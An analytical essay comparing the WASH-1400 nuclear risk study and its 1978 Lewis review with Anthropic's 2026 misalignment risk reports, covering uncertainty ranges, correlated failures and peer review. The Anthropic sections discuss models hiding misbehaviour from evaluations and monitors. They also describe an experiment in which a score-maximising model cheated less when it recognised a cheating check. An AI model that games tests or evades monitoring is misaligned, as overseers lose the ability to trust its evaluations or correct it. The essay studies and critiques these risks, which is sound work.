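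The pessimistic model was also fairly mild. The team claimed some experimental basis for its 1 percent figure. But if a tenth of rod failures were shared, as in the example of the three safeguards, all three rods would fail together once in 100,000 demands.

The NRC's staff took a better approach and started from an actual failure. During a test at an American-designed boiling-water reactor in Germany, operators had found the scram system inoperable. One such failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience is a rate of about 0.0015 per reactor-year. If plants test the system monthly, a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is inoperable when needed is about 0.0015 × 2/52, or 6 in 100,000.

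That was four to five times WASH-1400's estimate for the scram system. An estimate based on one event is uncertain, but the comparison suggests that the study's figure for the whole system was much less wrong than the rod calculation would imply. Where data were this scarce, Lewis and colleagues preferred to give a range instead of a single number and carry that range through the rest of the calculation.

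### The relief valves at Browns Ferry

The bounding method at least addressed a real problem. Elsewhere the team used a formula that did not describe how the equipment failed.

In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through cables that controlled much of the plant's safety equipment. The core survived, and the WASH-1400 team calculated how likely the fire had been to melt it. For this the team needed the probability that the relief valves, which operators open to lower the pressure so that low-pressure pumps can inject water, would have stopped working by any given time. The team had only one observation, the time at which the valves actually stopped working.

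It assumed that the valves had the same chance of failing in every minute, and used the observed time to failure as the average. Under this exponential model, the probability of failure by time *t* is 1 − e^(−t/t₀), where *t₀* is the average. When the valves failed, *t* equaled *t₀*, so the formula gives 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, as it would for any equipment and any observed time.

But these valves run on compressed air, and they had run out of it. Lewis and colleagues compared them with a car running out of petrol. Suppose a car always stops after about 300 miles on a tank. An exponential model fitted to one such trip gives the car a 28 percent chance of stopping within the first 100 miles and a 14 percent chance of still running after 600. The team used the same kind of model for repair times. The reviewers considered this extremely dubious, because every repair takes some minimum time and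 the model gives engineers a fair chance of finishing almost at once.

Some of the arbitrary steps made reactors look more dangerous. WASH-1400 sorted accidents into categories by the size of the radioactive release, then added to each category a tenth of the probability of the next larger and next smaller ones. This "smoothing" made a one-in-a-billion category about 100 times more likely if it was next to a one-in-a-million category. The overall effect was small, but Lewis and colleagues called the procedure "plain wrong" and remarked that people would have protested if it had lowered the risk estimate. The team's errors do not look like an attempt to push the answer in one direction. The reviewers could find these errors and calculate their effects because WASH-1400 had published its numbers.

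### The structure of Anthropic's August argument

Anthropic's August report gives a formula for misalignment risk but very few numbers to put in it. The company defines this risk as the total catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned computations, minus the harm its safeguards prevent. In the definition thezvi quotes, a computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution, Anthropic's public document on how it wants its models to behave. The computation must also be able to influence the model's output, and honest mistakes do not count.

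The analysis covers Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. Anthropic supports it with eight numbered claims, two of which narrow the problem. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Claim 7 is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that its eight listed pathways to catastrophe cover what matters. The pathways include undermining safety research, tampering with future models, operating outside the company's control, and interfering with other AI developers or governments.

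That leaves misalignment that arises unintentionally and does harm by one of the listed pathways. Anthropic breaks this down into three types, with three factors each. Anthropic calls unknown misalignment pervasive if it affects such a wide range of inputs that it should show up in training or testing, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Most of the ratings in the table come from the numbered claims.

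| Type of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low in combination with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

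Anthropic's form is more flexible than an event tree in one respect. Its last factor can take any value between zero and one, so it allows for a safeguard that prevents part of the harm. An event tree treats a valve as open or shut, though real valves sometimes leak, and Lewis and colleagues noted that fires are even harder to fit into such branches.

The formula is hard to dispute. thezvi calls its steps accounting identities, since every case of misalignment is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or dependent on context, but he doubts that anyone can measure the parts. An event tree is also correct by construction, and it is informative only when analysts have failure rates to put in it. WASH-1400 had failure records for pumps and valves, but no comparable record exists of how often training produces a severely misaligned model that nobody notices.

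The evidence for Claim 3 comes closest to such data. Because Anthropic does not rate the harm from pervasive misalignment, and is only moderately confident of mitigating it, the middle row of the table depends mainly on this claim. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" in the new ones.
- Experience with training processes that the company designed to produce bad behaviour suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
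- The training that Mythos 5 and Model 2 actually received is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it.
- The company's alignment assessment, a set of tests of how the models behave, makes it "unlikely".

Anthropic concludes from this evidence that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". This inference is legitimate if the four lines of evidence are reasonably independent, just as three independent safeguards are much more reliable than one. If the four lines of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason, together they justify little more confidence than the best one alone.

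Two of the lines also rely on data from other cases. The argument from earlier models assumes that Mythos 5 and Model 2 behave similarly because Anthropic trained them in similar ways, much as WASH-1400 extended its results from two reactors to 100. The experiments with adversarial training produced misbehaviour that was easy to see, so Anthropic infers that misbehaviour on that scale would also be noticeable if it arose by accident. Anthropic became less confident of this after the online AI model platform Hugging Face was hacked, an incident that thezvi traces to failures at OpenAI.

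### Claims that could fail together

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. The claim is not in the table because it does not rate any term in the formula. Anthropic uses it to reason that if models cannot hide misbehaviour well, and the company has looked for misbehaviour and found none, there is probably little to find.

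Most of the other claims need that inference. For Claim 2, Anthropic relies partly on having seen no hidden motive behind the misbehaviour it knows about. For Claim 3, it argues from earlier models and assumes it would have noticed severe misalignment in them. Its argument for Claim 4 is similar, but it has less confidence in it because context-dependent misalignment appears less often. Claims 5 and 6 concern the chance of catching harm in time. Anthropic defends Claim 7 by arguing that each listed pathway is either unlikely or one where it would detect the attempt, and for Claim 8 it relies partly on how hard it would be for a saboteur to escape monitoring. Nearly every claim would therefore weaken at once if models could hide what they were doing.

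Much of the evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests. thezvi reports that models performed badly when asked to reason without showing it, to leave things out of their written reasoning or to disguise their actions. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that this evidence all comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert abilities might recognise an evaluation and adjust its performance. The alignment assessment behind Claims 3 and 4 has the same weakness, so if models often recognise tests, both the direct evidence that they behave well and the evidence that they could not fake good behaviour become less reliable.

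An Anthropic experiment shows that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. The company trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to get high scores by any means. In one coding test, according to thezvi, the altered model cheated much less when the instructions presented the exercise as a check for cheating, and its reasoning often showed that it was holding back because the evaluators wanted it to. This change in the instructions made no significant difference to the original model. In settings with no score to maximise, the altered model seemed well behaved. Because Anthropic produced this behaviour on purpose, the experiment does not show how often it arises by accident, but it is a clear case of context-dependent misalignment in which a test result would mislead.

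Suppose testing misses a dangerous trait in a model one time in ten, and monitoring fails to stop the resulting harm one time in ten. If the two fail independently, harm gets through one time in 100. If half of each safeguard's failures happen because the model can evade both, harm gets through about one time in 20. As with the three safeguards, measuring each failure rate separately would not reveal the difference.

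The same problem arises in Claim 5. For harm that the company can reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to make many attempts, that many of them would happen where the company monitors, that monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then prevent the catastrophe. Suppose monitoring catches one attempt in ten. If the attempts are independent, a model that makes 50 of them has about a 1 in 200 chance of escaping notice. But if the monitors have a blind spot for this kind of behaviour, the attempts are not independent, and the monitors will miss all 50 for the same reason.

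thezvi doubts this argument because Anthropic already detects and tolerates milder misbehaviour, and a dangerous attempt might not stand out from it. He also points to the incidents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations, which it discovered only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Those were failures to notice models that, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to hide.

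Claim 6 has a related problem. The formula is correct only if each factor is conditional on the earlier ones, so Anthropic must ask how well its safeguards would work if a model were already pervasively misaligned and nobody had noticed. In that case, its testing would have failed badly and its understanding of its models would be wrong. thezvi thinks the company makes too little allowance for this and rejects the claim that mitigation would be "somewhat likely".

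### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic acknowledges most of these dependencies. It lists as limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and might recognise evaluations more often. It adds that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in a later passage that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

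The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude raised a concern, which thezvi shares, that Anthropic knows in advance which tests it will use to judge alignment, and that this may shape how it trains the models, even unintentionally. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in the evidence for Claim 2. When it published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 in cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

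These concessions did not change the individual claims, although Anthropic cited uncertainty when it raised the overall rating to "low". thezvi points out that Anthropic's belief that the arguments probably still support "very low" is hard to reconcile with Claim 8. The overall risk is a sum, so it cannot be smaller than any of its parts. If the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", the overall risk must be at least "low", even without an allowance for uncertainty.

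Claim 7 also matters to the total, because harm by an unlisted pathway adds to the sum however well the company has analysed the eight it lists. Lewis and colleagues faced the same question about whether WASH-1400 was complete. In the three years since its publication, nobody had found a new accident sequence big enough to double its risk estimate, yet some reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would appear. thezvi considers Anthropic's list useful but rejects Claim 7, because Anthropic had thought specifically about how to handle each of the eight pathways, and its confidence about them is therefore poor evidence of how it would handle one it had not anticipated.

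A reviewer can doubt the argument for a rating and still accept the rating. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the METR review by Jurkovic and colleagues as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. Mowshowitz himself thinks "low" is the minimum and "medium" would be more accurate. Lewis and colleagues could show that using a different average changed the control-rod figure 500-fold. Neither METR nor Mowshowitz can make the equivalent calculation for Claim 1, because Anthropic has not quantified the chance that the claim is false or how much the risk would rise if it were.

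## How uncertainty is stated and summarised

The calculations behind a risk estimate can fill hundreds of pages, but most readers see only the summary, so whoever writes it decides how much of the uncertainty they learn about. Lewis and colleagues described the 12-page executive summary of WASH-1400 as by far the most widely read part of the study among the public and policy makers.

### The headline figures in WASH-1400

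In the summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave the yearly chance that a person living near a reactor would die in a reactor accident as one in five billion. It printed this figure at the bottom of a table of everyday dangers, below the yearly risks of death from motor vehicles (one in 4,000), air travel (one in 100,000) and lightning (one in two million).

Two charts showed how often each kind of disaster kills a given number of people. On the chart of natural disasters, the curve for 100 nuclear plants ran beside the curve for meteors. The team estimated that the 100 plants together would have an accident killing 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, and that a meteor would strike a US population centre and kill as many about equally often. Hurricanes killed 1,000 people about once in 25 years and earthquakes about once in 50. For events that nobody had ever observed,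 the team calculated probabilities with methods similar to those it used for reactors. The reactor and meteor figures were therefore probably both calculated, whereas the hurricane figures came from history.

According to a footnote, the charts counted only deaths soon after the accident. The team left out delayed deaths for consistency, because it had no figures for those caused by other disasters. But unlike a plane crash, radiation may kill most of its victims through cancer many years later.

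The summary covered these cancers separately, as a yearly rate. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, it gave 170 extra cancers a year in an exposed population of ten million, which would normally have 17,000 a year. A note under the table said that most of the cancers would appear over a few decades. If the rate held for 30 years, the total would be about 5,000. The summary's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths at the same probability. A reader who looked only at the charts would have missed nearly all the harm from such an accident.

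Another table listed two expected deaths a year from reactors among the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor site. But a chance of one in five billion for each of those people comes to only 0.003 deaths a year. Delayed cancers may account for some of the difference, but the summary did not explain it.

### The uncertainty in the chart notes

In notes under the two charts, the team put its uncertainty at a factor of 4 either way for the number of deaths and a factor of 5 either way for the probabilities. The yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 or more people could therefore be anywhere from one in five million to one in 200,000.

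The one-in-five-billion figure had no such range. The summary also gave none where it stated the core melt frequency, about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or where it claimed that other events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The NRC's press release repeated the one-in-five-billion and 10,000-times figures. Hendrie quoted the release at length in 1979, and the passages he quoted contain no range for either figure.

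The notes also gave a range for the largest disasters on record, whose true probability the team thought might be up to 5 times higher or 20 times lower than its figure. The team therefore allowed for no more upward error in its probabilities for reactor accidents that had never happened than in its probabilities for these recorded disasters.

Operating experience could not justify so narrow a range. Reactors of the type in the study had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true rate had been one in 67 reactor-years, about 300 times the study's estimate, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of no melts in that time.

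### What the Lewis report found

Lewis and colleagues could not determine whether the accident probabilities in WASH-1400 were too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them against each other. WASH-1400 gave no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, as they had at Browns Ferry, and it often used cautious values out of regulatory habit. Both practices made reactors look more dangerous. Its weak treatment of common cause failures made them look safer, as would any important accidents it had missed.

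The group was certain, however, that the error bounds were too narrow. It called them "greatly understated" in general but could not say by how much. Its reasons included thin data, faulty statistics and the team's failure to carry uncertainties consistently from one stage of the calculation to the next. In a footnote, von Hippel went further than his colleagues and doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the core melt rate was far below the limit set by experience.

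The group also called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". The body of WASH-1400 contained the first systematic calculations of delayed cancers, genetic defects and contaminated land, which Lewis and colleagues counted among the study's achievements. The summary did not adequately convey how severe those consequences could be, or how uncertain the probabilities were. Lewis told the NRC that it was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, rather than a summary, and that it should not have been attached to the study.

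When the NRC disavowed the summary in January 1979, it also told its staff not to compare the study's overall results with other risks unless they indicated the wide range of uncertainty.

### Why the width of a range matters

Lewis's two findings on the numbers together imply a higher expected risk. WASH-1400 used log-normal distributions, so if its estimate was as likely to be too high as too low, a wider range raises the expected risk.

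An error factor is the ratio of an uncertain quantity's 95th percentile to its median. The study's median core melt frequency is one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 5 in 100,000. With an error factor of 5, there is a 5 percent chance that the true frequency is above 25 in 100,000 and a 5 percent chance that it is below 1 in 100,000. Both limits differ from the median by a factor of 5, but the upper one is 20 in 100,000 away and the lower one only 4 in 100,000, so the high values raise the mean above the median.

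The size of the effect follows from the shape of the curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the frequency's natural logarithm, then:

σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile. An error factor of 5 gives a σ of 0.98 and a mean 1.6 times the median, while an error factor of 30 gives a σ of 2.07 and a mean 8.5 times the median.

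| Error factor | Mean frequency per reactor-year | Average time between core melts in a fleet of 100 | Chance that the true frequency exceeds 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 in 100,000 | About 120 years | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.3 in 10,000 | About 75 years | 1.6% |
| 30 | 4 in 10,000 | About 24 years | 7% |

The median is the same in every row. Someone who wants to know how many accidents to expect needs the mean, which is five times higher in the last row than in the first. In that row, the analyst thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the true frequency is below the mean, because most of the mean comes from a small chance of a very high accident rate.

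The error factor of 30 is only an illustration, since Lewis's group did not propose one of its own. But if WASH-1400's medians were about right and its ranges much too narrow, the study understated the expected number of accidents. With ranges that narrow, its mean would be correct only if its medians were too high.

### How NUREG-1150 handled uncertainty

NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, calculated uncertainty as one of its main results. It covered Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the two plants WASH-1400 had analysed.

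The hardest questions were about events nobody had observed. One was how much pressure would build up in the containment if molten fuel burst out of the reactor vessel. WASH-1400's analysts had mostly settled such questions among themselves. The NRC used a formal procedure called expert elicitation for NUREG-1150, after critics objected to the use of expert opinion in a 1987 draft.

The analysts first picked the questions that were both very uncertain and important to the result. They then recruited panels of experts from national laboratories, universities, consulting firms and the nuclear industry. Specialists in decision analysis trained the panellists to express their beliefs as probabilities and warned them about common errors, especially overconfidence. The panels heard presentations on the evidence, and members had time to do their own analysis before meeting again to discuss it. Each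 expert then gave a probability distribution in a separate interview and explained the reasons for it. The analysts averaged these distributions, giving every expert equal weight.

Averaging the experts' probability distributions with equal weight preserves their disagreement. Suppose one expert thinks a containment has a 1 to 5 percent chance of failing, and another thinks the chance is 40 to 80 percent. The combined distribution has half its weight in each range. The geometric mean that WASH-1400 used for its control rods would have reduced this disagreement to a single number between the two ranges, which neither expert believed.

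A computer then drew one value from each input distribution, calculated the risk, and repeated this many times. This produced a distribution of risk estimates, and the NRC published its 5th and 95th percentiles, median and mean.

The results for Surry show that the choice between median and mean can change which risk looks larger. For accidents that begin with faults inside the plant, the median core damage frequency was 2.3 in 100,000 per reactor-year and the mean was 4 in 100,000. For earthquakes, based on hazard estimates from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the median was lower, at 1.5 in 100,000, but the mean was three times as high, at 12 in 100,000. The error factor was about 6 for internal faults and 29 for earthquakes.

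The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, had produced its own estimates of earthquake hazard, which lowered the mean for earthquakes to 2.5 in 100,000. The NRC published both sets of results side by side.

Elicitation leaves a record of who disagreed, how strongly and why, but experts can still share the same assumptions and overlook the same accidents.

### What "very low" and "low" mean

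Anthropic publishes no range for its ratings, and it is hard to tell what the words mean. Bowman and colleagues introduced "very low, but not fully negligible" in the 2025 pilot report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models do not pose a significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, but "significant" is also undefined.

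In a February 2026 report, mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave some reference points for the likelihood of sabotage. It would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work. It would consider such sabotage "highly plausible" if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. These examples show which facts would change the company's judgement, but Opus 4.6 fell somewhere between them.

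Anthropic also assesses two quantities. The marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. For sabotage, Anthropic judged both to be "very low but not negligible". The four overall ratings in the February table do not specify a period of time, as a reactor frequency always does. The period matters because a risk of one in 1,000 is far more worrying per week than per century.

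Anthropic does not always use its risk categories consistently. Only one of its February ratings was "low", a step above "very low". Directly below those ratings, the company wrote that it believed risks were "low" for each of the four threat models. In that sentence, "low" seems to cover every acceptable level of risk.

The scale is also coarse. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be higher than for earlier models but kept the rating at "very low". thezvi doubts that anyone has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium", and for that reason calls the overall conclusion "kind of vibey".

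A reasonable argument for using words is that a figure like one in five billion suggests knowledge that nobody has, and journalists and officials will quote it without its notes. Lewis and colleagues advised that where data were inadequate, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge and feel no pressure to quantify what they could not. But they made an exception for bounds. An analyst who cannot give a best estimate may still be able to defend a claim that the risk is below one in 100, which readers can compare with other evidence. Anthropic has avoided false precision but has not given bounds.

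The August report suggests one reason. According to thezvi's quotations from it, Anthropic writes that the probabilities for automated research are difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". In NUREG-1150, the NRC published the spread of its experts' estimates without waiting for consensus. Anthropic could do the same, and the spread would be informative even if nobody trusted the average.

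### The change from "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, describes the August increase in the misalignment rating as precautionary, because Anthropic cited greater uncertainty but thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

The reactor example suggests that the increase was more than a precaution. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as expected harm, which is a mean, and more uncertainty can raise a mean even if the most likely outcome stays the same.

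Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000 if Anthropic's main assumptions are correct and one in 100 if they are wrong. If the company is 99 percent sure of its assumptions, the overall chance is about one in 9,000. If an incident reduces its confidence to 90 percent, the overall chance rises to about one in 1,000. The expected harm is then about nine times as great, even though the assumptions are still probably correct and the argument built on them still gives one in 100,000.

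On this reading, "very low" describes the risk if the argument holds, and "low" describes the risk once Anthropic allows for being wrong. The two statements would then be compatible, but only the second would be a rating of risk as the company defines it. Similarly, thezvi writes that uncertainty about the model would lead him to call the overall risk "low" even if he broadly accepted all of Anthropic's claims and the company lowered its rating for deliberately engineered misalignment to "very low".

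A one-word rating cannot show whether the best estimate has risen or the range has widened. The difference matters because a higher estimate calls for better safeguards, while a wider range may call first for better tests. In February, Anthropic stated the two separately when it rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August, it let uncertainty change the misalignment rating itself. Readers comparing the two "low" ratings would need to know that Anthropic had arrived at them differently.

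In August, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in those in earlier reports. Some of this uncertainty came from the tests. Axios reported that Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered increases in ability. A test cannot show how much better the latest model is if every new model gets nearly full marks.

In its review of the February report, METR had already concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research, and it had significant concerns about the rigour of the argument. Like Lewis's finding on the error bounds, this conclusion means that readers should consider a wider range of possibilities than the rating suggests, but it does not mean that the risk is high.

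### Redacted caveats

Part of the uncertainty in Anthropic's reports is missing from the public versions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* acknowledges weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its models but gives the specifics only in the unredacted text. It says the company wanted to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The commentary calls this decision reasonable, and that seems right, since a detailed list would be most useful to a person or model trying to avoid the monitoring.

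The public report also lists ten controls that protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of them and did not say which six.

These redactions make the company's case look stronger than its own staff believe it to be, because they remove the caveats about a safeguard and leave its description. Withholding the description would make the case look weaker. A patient reader of WASH-1400 could find the factor of 5 under the charts and argue that it was too small, but a reader of the August report knows that the weaknesses exist and cannot judge how serious they are.

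Anthropic could reduce this problem without revealing anything useful to an attacker. For each redacted passage, it could state whether the full text makes the safeguard look stronger or weaker, and whether the difference was large enough to affect the rating.

### The stock-market filing and a researcher's estimate

Anthropic's other public statements on risk can sound much more alarming than its ratings. On 26 October 2026, it filed for a stock-market listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. SpaceX's filing had 38 in more than 250 pages.

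Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that people could use AI models to build deadly weapons, and that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. A month earlier, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company planned to warn of "catastrophic or existential risks".

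Anthropic had rated its misalignment risk as "low" ten weeks before the filing. The two documents are compatible because the filing lists what could happen without rating how likely it is. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to mention even remote dangers, since investors may sue over a risk it left out. The filing also warns about future models and accidents at other AI companies, which the August rating does not cover.

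A more direct challenge to the ratings seems to come from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The Straits Times gives the period as the next decade. Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of the company's 2025 pilot report, so he knows its risk assessments well. A colleague had recently resigned over similar concerns when he gave the estimate.

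| Statement | Systems | Period | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Mainly Claude Opus 4 | Summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| August 2026 risk report, misalignment | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | As of 15 July 2026 | "Low" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI in general | The next decade | Over 10% |
| Stock-market filing, October 2026 | Anthropic's models and other advanced AI, present and future | Open-ended | Not rated |

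Hubinger's estimate covers all AI, including systems that do not exist yet. Someone could believe, without contradiction, that today's Claude models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that much more capable systems, perhaps from another company, will probably pose a serious danger within ten years.

A 10 percent chance over a decade, spread evenly, is roughly 1 percent a year, or half a percent in the six months that may pass between risk reports. WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt somewhere among 100 reactors at half a percent a year, and found that such a melt would most likely cause no early deaths. If Hubinger expects most of the danger to come from later systems, the risk from current Claude models is much smaller than half a percent. Anthropic has not said whether it would call a risk of half a percent, or a tenth or a hundredth of that, "low".

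## Who reviews the estimate

Most readers of a risk report could not check its reasoning even with the full text, so they depend on reviewers who can. Lewis and colleagues thought only a deep and systematic peer review could give anyone confidence in a study as large as WASH-1400. But they cautioned that specialists who examine a study's data, methods and conclusions can establish that it meets the field's normal standards, but not that it is right.

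In 1974, reviewers inside the AEC made criticisms of WASH-1400 that had little effect. When Lewis's group repeated most of them in 1978, the NRC disowned the study's main numerical result.

### Comments on the 1974 draft

The AEC distributed a draft of WASH-1400 on 20 August 1974 and invited comments. Its own regulatory staff, who licensed reactors, set up a task force that questioned the study team and its contractors. Rasmussen received the task force's comments in December.

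The Atomic Energy Commission (1974) staff called the study a significant breakthrough and agreed that the risk from reactors was very low. They thought the team had exaggerated the frequency of core melts, partly because it treated partial failures, such as a pipe that cracks without breaking, as complete ones. But they also told Rasmussen that:

- The team had left out some possible causes of accidents without adequate reason, and its treatment of earthquakes was "too shallow to justify the conclusions reached".
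- It had stated a range of uncertainty for the overall risk without showing any calculation behind it.
- It had used medians instead of means, which made accident sequences look about half as likely as they should.
- In some categories of radioactive release, most of the probability came from the "smoothing" step and not from the accidents the team had assigned to that category.
- The text needed more equations, numbers and computer code to go with its descriptions.

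The staff knew the subject, had access to the team and did not want to discredit the study. They reported almost eleven months before the final version came out, but Lewis's group still found most of these weaknesses in it.

The team received more than 1,800 pages of comments. The Environmental Protection Agency, the American Physical Society, the Atomic Industrial Forum, UCS and the Electric Power Research Institute were among the organisations that responded. According to the press release that Hendrie quoted in 1979, the team carefully considered every comment. It sorted similar ones into groups and answered each group in an appendix.

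Lewis and colleagues accepted the grouping but found that the team had ignored or evaded some cogent criticisms. Reviewers had often suggested labelling the deaths in the executive summary's figures as early deaths, since the figures left out later cancers. Several had also asked the team to correct where the curves for other disasters changed from recorded events to extrapolation. The team made neither change. To defend its fault trees, it presented 50 cases in which the observed failure rate was within a factor of four of the prediction, but did not mention that these cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single part. Accurate predictions for such devices are weak evidence that the method works for an emergency cooling system, where the hard part is combining many components.

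The team contradicted its own figures in one of its answers to critics, who had worried that an accident would contaminate groundwater. It said that even if the groundwater ran into a fairly small river, with a flow of 13,000 cubic feet per second, the concentration of radioactive strontium would stay well below the permitted maximum. Elsewhere in the study, it had put the release at more than 100 curies (a unit of radioactivity) a day for a year. A river of that size carries about 32 billion litres a day, so each litre would contain about three billionths of a curie, ten times the limit for drinking water at the time.

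An industry reviewer told Lewis's group that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 of them remained in the final version.

Lewis and colleagues blamed others as well as the study team. They complained that in reactor safety a peer comment had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything", and that responsible comments got lost among the rest. They also wrote that some of the NRC's staff had developed a "siege mentality" and had stubbornly defended the control-rod calculation long after they should have given it up. The study team, for its part, had invited political argument by presenting its conclusions, in the executive summary and two chapters of the main report, in a way that suggested the risks were acceptable. That argument used up some of the effort of the few organisations that had the resources for a technical review.

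Reviewers also had little time. The final version appeared 14 months after the draft, before many critics had finished their reviews. The Union of Concerned Scientists published its critique in August 1977.

Some of the team's last-minute changes had no outside review. In the draft, the team calculated radiation doses with figures from a 1959 international report, and inhaled material was the major cause of early deaths. In the final version, it used new figures, apparently developed specially for the study, and inhalation became a minor cause. As far as Lewis's group knew, neither the international nor the US expert body on radiation protection had reviewed the new figures.

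### How the NRC chose the Lewis group

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, held hearings on WASH-1400 in June 1976. The following March he asked the NRC to convene a group that included critics of the study and people from outside the agency to write a new executive summary. He believed the existing summary had given a misleading impression of how certain and comprehensive the conclusions were.

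The NRC thought a new summary would be unproductive. Instead, it offered an independent review of the comments on the final version and of recent progress in risk assessment. Udall did not press the point, but he insisted that the reviewers concentrate on what the study did and did not show about reactor safety.

Saul Levine, who had managed WASH-1400 from day to day, helped choose the people who would review it. He was by then the NRC's director of research, and he asked Lewis to chair the group. The two men redrafted its terms of reference and drew up a list of members, which the commissioners approved.

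The seven members had mixed backgrounds, which makes this flaw less serious than it looks on paper. Lewis, Robert Budnitz and Frank von Hippel had served on the American Physical Society's study of reactor safety, which Lewis had chaired, and von Hippel was a well-known critic of WASH-1400. Herbert Kouts had directed reactor safety research at the AEC and then at the NRC while the study was under way. Walter Loewenstein worked for the Electric Power Research Institute and William Rowe for the Environmental Protection Agency. Fredrik Zachariasen was a physicist at the California Institute of Technology.

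In 1978, before the group had finished, Budnitz accepted a job as Levine's deputy. Some people thought he could no longer judge the study credibly. Lewis kept him on and explained why in a letter to Hendrie. He considered Budnitz honest and important to the group's balance, and pointed out that people could raise similar questions about Kouts, von Hippel and himself. He wrote that he would not be surprised if several members had research money from the NRC. But he rejected the idea that "only those who have no prior experience in a subject are credible".

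The group's severe findings suggest that Lewis was right, at least about this group. Its members openly held different loyalties, and they could also disagree in print, as von Hippel did twice.

The group met twelve times between August 1977 and September 1978, a period about twice as long as Lewis had planned. It heard testimony from industry, the NRC and critics of both, and it obtained internal memoranda. Lewis told Hendrie that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group.

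Even with this access, the members struggled to follow WASH-1400. The study was nearly a foot thick, with no index and no consecutive page numbering. Every member had tried to find out how the team had handled a particular subject, and had searched the main report and one appendix after another without finding a definitive answer. One appendix repeated about thirty pages of the main report word for word, and another referred readers to both copies without saying they were identical. The group called this obscurity a major failing because it had crippled many critics' efforts to check the work, but it didn't conclude that the obscure calculations were wrong.

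The group's own review was incomplete on rates of human error, which heavily affected WASH-1400's results. None of the members was an expert on the subject, and few outside critics had commented on it. The specialists they consulted thought the estimates were well done, but Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had substantively reviewed them. Six months after their report, operator error worsened the accident at Three Mile Island.

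### What the NRC withdrew in January 1979

The NRC accepted the group's findings. In the statement of 18 January 1979 that Hendrie sent to Congress, it took five steps:

- It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary.
- It agreed that the peer review of WASH-1400 had been inadequate, and promised to make effective review part of its risk assessment work.
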